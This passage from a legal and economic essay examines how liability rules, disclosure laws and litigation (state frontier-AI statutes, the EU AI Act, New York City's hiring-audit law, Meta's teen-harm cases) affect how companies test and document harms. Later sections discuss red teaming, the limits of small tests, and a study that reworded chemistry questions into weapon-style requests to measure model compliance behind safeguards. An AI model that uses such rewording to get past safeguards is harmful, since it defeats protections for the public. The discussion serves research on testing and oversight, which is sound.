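All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million in California. The other two states set the same limit for a first violation and a $3 million limit for later ones.

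The 2025 version of New York's law was harsher. It allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. It also prohibited knowingly misleading omissions, according to *Guide to the RAISE Act*, but the final text does not mention omissions. A court could still find a half-truth misleading. For instance, if a developer published its success rate on easy tests and left out its failures on hard ones, the attorney general could argue that the summary as a whole misled the public. It would be harder to bring a case over a subject the summary never raised.

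Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The word "incomplete" covers some omissions, but only after the Commission has asked.

#### Use in private lawsuits

New York and Illinois do not let private citizens sue over violations of these laws, and in California only the attorney general can recover the fines. But all three laws leave existing rights and remedies intact. A family suing for negligence could quote a published summary, and the statutes would not stop it from requesting the unpublished results in discovery.

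The states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a journalist cannot get a report from the agency that received it. The exemption is not an audit privilege, because the statutes do not protect the developer's own copy from a plaintiff. The statutes also require a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years, and Illinois requires a developer to keep its unredacted audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward.

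The AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation, and officials must not disclose the confidential information they receive. Claimants would have to seek the evidence through national courts, for instance under the revised Product Liability Directive.

### The worked example with a fine

Fines of this size may be too small to change the developer's decision in the worked example. Suppose the law required the test and a regulator always caught a developer that skipped it. A $1 million fine would raise the expected cost of not testing from $3 million to $4 million. Testing and a full repair would cost $5 million, so the developer would still not test.

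A $3 million fine would raise the cost of not testing to $6 million, which is enough if a full repair is possible. With a partial repair, testing costs $6.3 million under ordinary damages, so the fine would have to exceed $3.3 million. Under triple damages, testing costs $15.3 million and the fine would have to exceed $12.3 million. If the regulator caught only half of the developers that skipped the test, each of these fines would have to double.

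The European maximum is much larger. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million. Even with triple damages, testing would be worthwhile if the company had a slightly more than 2% chance of paying that fine. The Commission may impose much less.

A mandate can also work through private lawsuits, because courts in many states treat violating a safety law as evidence of negligence. In the example, such evidence would raise the 30% chance of liability for an untested failure. An increase to 80% would add $5 million to the expected cost of not testing, more than the largest state fine. The violation would help only plaintiffs with the kind of injury the law aims to prevent, so the chatbot user's family probably could not rely on a statute about catastrophic risk.

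### The federal bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate developers and their frontier models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

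These evaluators would examine the models, which the Illinois law does not require its auditors to do. But *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they would not need a licence. A licensing system, such as the one in the Ohio bill, lets the government remove an evaluator that approves dangerous products. The payment rule also leaves a commercial pressure in place, because an evaluator's findings could not affect its fee but might affect whether it gets the next year's contract.

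The 72-hour duty would apply only if an evaluator concluded that a risk was imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The evaluator would not have to send the department an urgent report about other serious weaknesses.

The dispute over disclosure was mainly about state law. The draft would override some state rules on disclosure and incident reporting. Such rules make up much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. BagheeraAltered (2026) notes in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* that the override was already dividing Democrats. If a federal law replaced published summaries with confidential reports to a department, plaintiffs and outside researchers would lose information that the states now make public. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite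 it.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. In a statement to Politico, which Bot Mutiny quotes, Anthropic's spokesperson called the bill's contents "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating to federal and state lawmakers since June.

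### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias tests of hiring software since July 2023, so it is useful evidence of how mandates work in practice. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The law does not require employers to stop using a tool with a low ratio, but candidates can still sue.

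For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool does not qualify, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers called this uncertainty "null compliance".

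Auditors told researchers that some employers paid for an audit but, on their lawyers' advice, did not publish it. The lawyers considered a poor ratio on a public website more dangerous than the penalty for leaving it off. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts as a separate violation. Daily fines could therefore exceed $500,000 over a year, but the city would have to detect the violations to impose them.

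Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for a related study, *Auditing Work*. Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and software vendors, and people in the industry disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law during its first two years. The department responsible had received only two complaints about hiring tools. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls.

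A mandate this weakly enforced works much like a voluntary system. Employers with good results can publish them, while those with bad results can stay silent and look the same as employers that never tested. The high ratios in the published audits fit that pattern, although they would also fit a market in which most tools were fair. The auditors' accounts of legal advice suggest that at least some employers withheld bad results, and show that fear of lawsuits may lead a company to do so even when the law requires publication.

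Local Law 144 is weaker evidence on whether a duty to publish reduces testing. Nobody knows how many employers tested their tools before the law or how many unpublished audits exist. The students also searched soon after enforcement began, so some employers may have complied later.

### Minimal tests and lawyerly wording

Critics of mandates expect companies to run the smallest test that satisfies the law and have lawyers write the description. The state laws on frontier models give developers a reason to do both. A developer that promises 400 long conversations in its framework and runs only 300 has violated the law, but the attorney general would struggle to prove a violation if the developer had promised only "appropriate testing". A developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

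Lawmakers could specify the tests that developers must run. If the law required a developer to run 400 long conversations with simulated users in distress, the developer could tell a jury that the test was compulsory. Companies' results would also be easier to compare. *Test Design*, a theoretical economics paper, finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that raising the standard for a pass can make the market more efficient.

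But a specified test covers only what its writers anticipated. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of bicycle brakes, which American manufacturers must test with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists fire for 30 minutes but not whether its smoke is poisonous. Local Law 144 requires figures by sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit could miss that a tool marks down older applicants. AI models change faster than products like mattresses, and developers can train a model to do well on a test they know in advance. The AI Act's reference to state-of-the-art methods allows the tests to change but leads to more argument about what the law requires.

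Independent auditors can check whether a developer ran the tests it described. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer and must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted ones. The auditor must also describe any significant departure from the law's requirements. Such an audit should reveal, for example, that a company ran only 300 of the 400 test conversations it promised.

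The Illinois auditor mainly judges whether the developer complied with the law and with its own framework, and a vague framework is easy to comply with. The law does not require the auditor to test the model. The audit is therefore most useful when the developer makes specific promises, and the developer decides how specific to be. For security reasons, the developer can also restrict note-taking and copying, and it can redact the report before publishing it. Even the attorney general is entitled only to the redacted version.

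Penalties for omission would deal with lawyerly wording more directly. If leaving out a known failure were penalised as heavily as lying about it, a lawyer could no longer protect the company by deleting a paragraph from the system card. Such penalties can have side effects. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) modelled companies that risk lawsuits for hiding bad news from investors. The companies volunteered less good news because investors already found silence reassuring. Marinovic and Varas still concluded that stricter rules could be an efficient way to get information to the market.

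However, a developer can omit only the failures it knows about. The company that stopped after 2,000 short conversations would have none to omit, so a heavy penalty for omission would give it another reason not to run long ones. Lawmakers who want developers to be candid in system cards would need to combine the penalty with a requirement to run particular tests, and with fines much larger than those in the state laws.

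## Whether companies study harms less after their research is used against them

The economic models predict that a company will study harm less once its findings have hurt it. Wagner's figures on chemicals could not be used to test this prediction. The best record for testing it concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Its staff studied how the platforms affected teenagers, a former employee leaked the research, and state governments and families then used it in court. Their lawsuits also revealed messages in which Meta's staff discussed what to study and what the company's lawyers had told them to change.

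### The leak and Zuckerberg's email

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles based on documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), had copied before leaving the company. A slide from 2019 said that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. State attorneys general opened a nationwide investigation in 2021, according to Fortune (2026), and 29 states sued in 2023.

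In the month of the leak, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in an email to colleagues that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff". As far as he knew, Apple had nobody reviewing content and had not built up staff or research on the drawbacks of its approach. "This has worked surprisingly well for them," he added. He also complained that Meta's own reporting made its platforms appear to contain more harmful material than anyone else's. The email became public in 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico, and AppleInsider quotes it at length.

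The email shows that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, saw the same advantage in ignorance that Wagner described among chemical manufacturers. It is weaker evidence that he acted on it. The passages AppleInsider quotes contain no order to stop research, and they concern criticism, not legal damages. The comparison with Apple is also poor. As AppleInsider points out, Apple runs a private messaging service while Meta runs public social networks, so Apple may have attracted less criticism because of what it sells. Apple had also worked on detecting images of child sexual abuse, and Zuckerberg noted that critics attacked it for trying.

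### What the whistleblowers describe

Arturo Béjar, who once led child safety work at Meta, testified in August 2026 that internal studies found young users having harmful experiences far more often than the company admitted, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). By his account, the research was informative, and his complaint is about what Meta published.

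Jason Sattizahn, who studied users of Meta's virtual reality products, says the company's in-house lawyers pushed him to change his findings. He and another former researcher told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Meta had suppressed evidence about children's safety in virtual reality. Meta replied that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in its virtual reality division, some of them on young people's safety and wellbeing. It gave no comparable figure for earlier years. A count of approvals also does not show how many studies lawyers narrowed or how many researchers decided were not worth proposing.

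### The order in Washington, D.C.

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law. During discovery, Meta handed over four documents containing messages between its researchers, dated November 2022 to July 2023. When the District pointed out that they might contain legal advice, Meta took them back and claimed attorney-client privilege. Judge Yvonne Williams rejected that claim on 23 October 2025, in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*.

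In two of the documents, as Williams describes them, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable. The stated reason was that government investigators could use those parts. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk. The fourth recounted advice about a presentation on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research.

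The researchers had planned to give the presentation to Meta's executives, and what executives know can affect punitive damages. Advice that leads researchers to soften such a presentation can therefore reduce the company's legal risk.

Williams rejected two of the District's arguments, that Meta had lost the privilege by listing the withheld documents inadequately and that it had lost it through public statements, such as an executive's 2021 denial that the company buried research it disliked. But she agreed that the crime-fraud exception applied. Under D.C. law, the exception also covers other serious misconduct that undermines the legal process. Federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health had begun by October 2022, and Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had then sought and followed advice to obscure its liability in them.

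Probable cause is a low standard, and Williams wrote in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had acted on the advice. The documents are also second-hand, since they contain researchers' accounts of what lawyers had told them, although Meta did not dispute their accuracy. Meta told Bloomberg Law (*Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025) that these were routine discussions and that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed". That could be true even if lawyers had stopped a study from running, because there would have been no findings to delete.

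Meta asked Williams to reconsider. She refused in January 2026 and accused the company of "sleight of hand" in its new description of the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*).

### Why judges in California disagreed

Within ten days of that refusal, two California courts examined the same four documents and upheld the privilege. Judges issued more rulings over the following months.

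| Date | Court | Decision on the lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2025 | D.C. Superior Court | Not privileged, because of the crime-fraud exception |
| 12 January 2026 | Federal court, Northern California | Privileged, but Meta must hand over earlier versions of the research documents |
| 15 January 2026 | State court, Los Angeles | Privileged, so long as nobody destroys or conceals evidence |
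| 18 May 2026 (unsealed in June) | Federal court, Northern California | Privileged, but Meta must hand over the original version of a slide deck |
| 16 July 2026 | D.C. Court of Appeals | Refuses to overturn the D.C. order |
| 21 August 2026 | Federal court, Northern California | No blanket privilege for lawyers' comments on ongoing research |

The federal court in California accepted that a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence, or alter it irreversibly, could fall within the crime-fraud exception, but it found that neither had happened. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, reviews the court's reasons for each of four documents. Two were about changing the wording of a proposal for MYST, a study of young people, and one person in the discussion wrote that the wording "ultimately" stayed as it was. The third was about redesigning the same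 study. In the fourth, Meta's lawyers suggested several changes to a set of slides, and the slides did change.

Meta had kept the earlier versions of all this material. The court ordered it to hand them over so that the plaintiffs could show a jury what had changed, but let it withhold the lawyers' advice. If the earlier versions turned out not to exist, the plaintiffs could renew their request. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang took the same approach in May when he rejected the states' attempt to obtain lawyers' messages about a slide deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

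The D.C. and federal rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Williams asked whether Meta had used its lawyers to obscure its liability, while the federal court asked whether any evidence had been lost. Meta could have used its lawyers that way without any evidence being lost. The law also differs between the two jurisdictions, as the federal court noted. The federal court also considered sworn statements from Meta's employees that Williams had declined to take into account.

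The Los Angeles ruling matters most for whether companies will study harm. The judge held that the privilege covers a lawyer's advice about the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Editing a finished report leaves an earlier version for the other side to discover, but if a lawyer persuades a company to drop a study before it starts, there is almost nothing to discover, and the advice is privileged under this ruling.

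Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to overturn Williams's order. Their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argued that she had treated ordinary legal advice as misconduct. Lawyers routinely warn employees against presenting one person's speculation as the company's conclusion, or writing "this is negligence" in their notes. The brief cites a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. The groups argued that if judges can expose such advice, companies may stop asking for it and censor themselves instead.

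This is a good defence of correcting careless wording, but it is less convincing for the third document, which, as Williams read it, was about whether a study should go ahead and in what form. The groups' argument also has the awkward implication that if lawyers everywhere give this kind of advice, Meta is unusual mainly in that outsiders have read about it.

The appeals court let the order stand but did not say that Williams was right. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), it would have intervened only if the record had "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta used legal advice to further a fraud.

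A month later the federal trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, took a stricter view of privilege than Kang had. Meta wanted to stop Sattizahn from testifying about its lawyers. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that she said a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice and therefore not protected. She would still have ruled on each communication separately, and she found one disputed document privileged. She also doubted that Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook.

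### The verdicts of March 2026

By then two juries had found Meta liable. On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that the company had misled users about the safety of its platforms and had endangered children. Jurors imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, a total of $375 million (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Landmark Verdicts Could Unleash New Legal Playbook Over Social Media Harms*), which implies 75,000 violations.

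The next day a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said their platforms had hooked her as a child and damaged her mental health. It awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

Internal research served a different purpose in each trial. New Mexico's case was about deception, so the state needed to contrast what Meta knew with what it told the public. Jurors watched a recorded deposition in which lawyers asked Zuckerberg what internal research had revealed about young users' bad experiences (Lee, *'That's not what we're trying to do'*, 2026). In Los Angeles, K.G.M. had to show that the companies knew of a danger and failed to warn her. The jury agreed by ten votes to two (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Verdicts against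 Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech*, 2026). Her lawyers said that evidence of what the companies knew had swayed the jury.

K.G.M.'s lawyers have an interest in that explanation, and the research was only part of the evidence. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) reports that in New Mexico, state investigators went undercover on Meta's platforms, and witnesses testified that the company sent the authorities large numbers of useless reports about child abuse. Both juries saw internal messages as well as formal studies.

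Many of the most quotable lines in these cases come from staff messages. Tech Oversight (2025), an advocacy group, quotes an internal chat in which an employee said that targeting 11-year-olds "feels like tobacco companies". In another message, an employee called Instagram a drug. Even if Meta had closed its research teams, it could still have had to hand over messages like these.

### What has happened since

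Meta said it would appeal both verdicts. In June 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the states' federal case to go to trial. Her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compared public statements with internal documents. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Congress in 2021 that he did not believe the research suggested Meta's products were addictive. A 2019 presentation on teenagers' wellbeing had described addiction as common on Instagram. Meta argued that social media addiction is not a recognised diagnosis, but the judge thought a jury could reasonably find its denials untrue.

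In August a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harm to the state's children, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. That brought the total there to $942 million. Investors seemed untroubled, according to AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, so the judgments equaled less than six days' profit.

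The states' case cost Meta much more. Their trial opened in Oakland in August, and AEI reports that they sought roughly $200 billion in penalties. In the second week, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, and separately with Texas for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). About $12 billion of the larger sum is guaranteed, and the rest depends on whether Meta's competitors accept similar terms. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

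Because of the settlement, a judge in Washington will probably never decide whether Meta followed its lawyers' advice, the question Williams left open. In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion, but that was in a different case, about privacy and content moderation on Facebook (AP, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

### Whether Meta did less research

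Meta kept studying harm after the leak. Its researchers were working on MYST in late 2022 and 2023. According to a 2023 Instagram presentation, 56% of the teenage users surveyed found it hard to manage their time on social media. Those who said that their use interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. The presentation called such use a "driver of churn", meaning it made people leave. Meta therefore had a commercial reason to study the problem, whatever its lawyers thought, and a chatbot developer has a similar reason to find out why users stop using its product.

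None of this shows how much research Meta did before and after 2021. It might have fallen by half, or it might have grown while moving to safer subjects. Plaintiffs also choose the documents that help them most, so court records probably exaggerate how often lawyers interfered. But studies that nobody dared to propose leave no documents, which biases the record in the other direction.

There is better evidence that Meta changed how its researchers designed and described their work. Lawyers discussed redesigning one study and suggested edits to slides, and the slides changed. It is still unclear how this affected what the company learned, because a redesign might remove a badly worded question or the one question whose answer would have been embarrassing. Comparing the versions of the MYST proposal would probably show which.

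There is less evidence about how widely companies share their research internally. After a leak, a company has an obvious reason to let fewer employees open its research, even if it expects no lawsuits.

### Publicity, leaks and lawsuits

The leak came first and almost immediately brought both bad publicity and an investigation by the states, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. In an email from this period, Zuckerberg complained that Meta got more criticism than a company that studied less, which suggests a concern about publicity. The messages from 2022 and 2023 suggest a concern about liability, because the researchers recorded the lawyers' reasons, including that investigators and plaintiffs might use the research.

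An earlier episode suggests that Meta could drop unwelcome research without a leak or a wave of lawsuits to prompt it. In 2020 it worked with the survey company Nielsen on a study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to a brief that plaintiffs filed in the federal litigation, Meta then called off further work and dismissed the result as a product of negative media coverage. Meta says it stopped because the study's method was flawed. If the plaintiffs are right, Meta was already avoiding bad news about its products before the lawsuits gave its lawyers a larger part in doing so.

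An audit privilege, one proposal for protecting test results from use in court, would have removed some of the lawyers' reasons for editing the MYST proposal. It would not have prevented a leak to a newspaper, and it would have done little to reduce an executive's reluctance to pay for studies that make the company look bad.

### Whether the edits did more damage than the findings

The Los Angeles trial offers a partial test. The state court had ruled that the lawyers' advice was privileged, and the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, restricted what Sattizahn could say. The jury still awarded punitive damages. The internal documents it saw, including those about the effects on children, were damaging enough without the account of the lawyers' edits.

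The edits might have mattered more in Oakland. On 21 August, Gonzalez Rogers refused to give Meta a blanket privilege over Sattizahn's testimony, and the parties announced their settlement on 26 August. The timing suggests the ruling may have influenced the settlement, but Meta had many other reasons to settle, including the size of the states' demand and Zuckerberg's expected appearance before the jury. The states' claims relied heavily on Meta's own research and communications, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

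So the findings appear to have caused most of the legal damage, particularly where they contradicted executives' public statements. The edits did little to help Meta because it had to produce the earlier versions anyway, and the plaintiffs could then compare the versions, which could make the company look as if it had something to hide. Claiming privilege did delay the disclosure of some documents. Atkins (2026), in *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log*, reports a complaint that Meta did not hand over more than 73,000 documents it had listed as privileged until months after the deadline for gathering facts.

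A general counsel could draw either of two lessons from this. One is to make public statements match the research, which would have weakened the deception claims in New Mexico and Oakland. The other is to intervene while a study is still an idea, before there is a draft to compare with the final version. The second is cheaper, and the Los Angeles ruling protects the lawyer who recommends it.

### The data that would settle it

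Meta could answer much of this question by listing every study its staff proposed since about 2018, with the subject, whether managers approved it, whether lawyers reviewed it, what changed and how many employees could read the result. Researchers could compare the number of studies of harm to teenagers with the number on neutral subjects, such as how quickly the app loads. If both numbers fell by the same proportion, budget cuts would be a more likely explanation than legal risk.

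The timing of any fall in research would help separate the causes. A fall concentrated in studies of harm and starting in late 2021 would suggest that the leak and its publicity were the cause, while one that began only after October 2022, when the federal cases were brought together, would suggest that liability was. TikTok, Snap and YouTube are a useful comparison because plaintiffs sued them in the same litigation, but none had a leak on the scale of Haugen's. If all three cut back at the same time as Meta, the lawsuits would be the best explanation.

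A list of proposed studies would still miss those that researchers never suggested. Confidential interviews could reveal some of them. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods used such interviews to learn how lawyers restrict investigations of data breaches.

The settlement will give an independent auditor access to Meta's internal documents, but the auditor's task is to check the new protections for teenagers. The states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, according to an expert quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Meta also says the settlement will establish an independent foundation for research on social media, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Such a foundation could study teenagers without Meta's lawyers editing the results, but it would need Meta's data to do what the company's own researchers can.

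## Which failures go unseen when legal risk shapes testing

Meta's lawyers advised researchers to change a study that already existed, but fear of a damaging record can also affect earlier decisions that look purely technical, such as how many trials to run, whether to ask job applicants their race, or which version of a model to test. Each decision can hide a particular kind of failure. Many of these choices also save time or money, so a gap in testing alone doesn't show that lawyers caused it.

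### Rare failures and small tests

If a model fails in 0.1% of uses, a tester who runs 300 trials has a 74% chance of seeing no failures (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74). A tester who runs 30,000 trials will record about 30. If people use the model 10 million times a day, it fails about 10,000 times a day whichever test the company ran.

The small test will usually leave a one-line result of no failures in 300. The large one will leave about 30 transcripts that a plaintiff's lawyer can read to a jury. A company that wants to avoid damaging records therefore has a reason to prefer the small test, but its engineers then have no failures to examine and can't tell whether a repair has helped. A repair that halved the failure rate would cut the count in the large test from about 30 to about 15, while the small test would probably find nothing before or after.

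If n independent trials produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. At a higher rate, a test with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. If the rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p and falls to 5% when pn is about 3.

| Size of test | Chance of finding nothing if the model fails in 0.1% of uses | Highest plausible failure rate after a clean result | Failures a day at that rate, with 10 million uses |
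|---|---|---|---|
| 300 trials | 74% | 1% | 100,000 |
| 30,000 trials | Practically zero | 0.01% | 1,000 |

Finding no failures in 300 tests helps a company show that its executives didn't know of a problem. But it is poor evidence of reasonable care if the company expected 10 million uses a day, because a plaintiff's expert can show that the tests could not rule out 100,000 daily failures.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a tester runs 30 prompts ten times each, and the model responds to each prompt in much the same way every time, the 300 trials provide little more information than 30 would, and the highest plausible failure rate is about 10%. The invented chatbot's 2,000 clean short conversations put its failure rate in short conversations below 0.15%, but gave no information about long ones.

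Red teaming doesn't solve this problem, because testers who are looking for failures don't behave like ordinary users. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews with practitioners and participants, most of them in 2023, and on observation of three public red-teaming events. One practitioner compared red teaming to a rapid COVID-19 test, because a positive result probably means there is a problem but a negative one doesn't rule it out.

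The same practitioner said that testers who receive a list of known harms tend to stick to it, even when the organisers encourage them to look further. Whoever writes the list therefore greatly influences what the testers find. If a lawyer removes self-harm from the list, the testers may never try a conversation about it.

### Bias without demographic data

An auditor can't measure bias without knowing who belongs to which group, and many companies never collect that information. Sometimes the law stops them. Regulation B, which contains the self-test privilege, generally forbids American lenders from asking applicants about their race, with exceptions for purposes such as mortgage monitoring and self-tests. In other cases, a company may prefer not to hold data that a plaintiff could use to calculate a disparity.

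Invented applications avoid part of the problem, because the tester decides which group each applicant belongs to. They show whether a model reacts to a name or a stated age, but they can miss bias that works through other details. Suppose a hiring tool marks down long career breaks, which more women than men have taken. Two applications identical except for the name will get the same score, but the tool will still reject more women.

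An auditor can also guess each real applicant's group, for instance from surnames and addresses, but wrong guesses make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50% of one group and 35% of another group of the same size. The impact ratio is 0.7, below the warning level of 0.8. If the auditor guesses correctly for 80% of the applicants in each group, and the errors are unrelated to whom the tool selects, the measured selection rates are 47% and 38%. The measured ratio is then about 0.81, above the warning level.

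A fifth of the people the auditor places in the first group belong to the second, so the measured selection rate for the first group is 80% × 50% + 20% × 35%, or 47%. The same reasoning gives a measured rate of 38% for the second group. The ratio of the measured rates is 0.81, so the tool appears to pass. A plaintiff's expert who had to rely on the same guesses would get the same result.

The auditor could correct for this by measuring how often the guesses are wrong. That would require knowing the true group of only a sample of applicants, who could volunteer it to an outside body so that the employer never saw it. Auditors can still have trouble getting access, as they did under New York City's hiring law.

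### What a model can do without its safeguards

In the chatbot example, the filter reduced failures from 12 to 2 in 400 long conversations. A report that gave only the 2 failures would be accurate, but readers wouldn't learn how much the chatbot's safety depended on the filter. The filter could stop working after a software update, a user could find wording that gets past it, or another company could build a product on the same model without it.

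*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that AI companies should test their models both before and after adding safeguards and report both results. It illustrates the point with four models, since replaced by newer ones. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They then reworded the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often the model complied.

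| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 looked equally dangerous when judged only by their knowledge, although GPT-4o complied with requests far more often. In compliance, o1 looked much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, but someone who broke through o1's safeguards would have reached a model that had more chemistry knowledge. Bowen and colleagues present this as a demonstration, not a safety assessment, and they chose their risk thresholds arbitrarily.

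Practice has since improved at some companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, lists tests on models with safeguards removed or refusals reduced at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Google DeepMind gave outside testers versions without the relevant filters. The index found no mention of such tests in the reports of DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. It mainly covers dangers such as weapons and hacking, so it doesn't show how often developers test a chatbot's responses to distressed users with the filters off.

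A lawyer might well dislike the failure count from testing without safeguards, since it is the chatbot company's worst figure. But leaving it out would weaken the company's legal defense, because the drop from 12 failures to 2 is its best evidence that it took care, and it can't show the drop without the first number.

### Findings passed on in conversation

Unrecorded findings are of little use to the team that tests the next version. Suppose the earlier version failed in 12 of 400 long conversations and the next one fails in 8. A team with both counts can calculate that the difference might easily be due to chance, but if it has heard only that "a few per cent" failed before, it can't tell whether the model has improved.

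AI developers need this history more than most software companies do because a model's misbehaviour can't be definitively patched, as practitioners told Singh and colleagues. Developers have to keep the prompts that caused a failure and rerun them on each new version.

Staff are also less likely to measure a problem properly if the first finding wasn't written down. One practitioner explained that a company can't base a policy on a single example, so staff have to collect similar cases and look for a pattern before they can show how serious a problem is. That is harder to do when they have only a remark from a meeting to start with. The interviews don't show how often companies avoid writing findings down for legal reasons, although some lawyers have asked for no written report after data breaches.

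Non-disclosure agreements can keep a company from learning what outside experts find. Experts told Singh and colleagues that they often chose not to raise a safety issue with the company that had hired them, because they had signed such agreements and feared that discussing the issue under the contract would stop them from writing or speaking about it publicly later. Consultants who did report problems rarely heard what the developer had done about them, so they couldn't check whether a repair had worked.

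### Outside testers and terms of service

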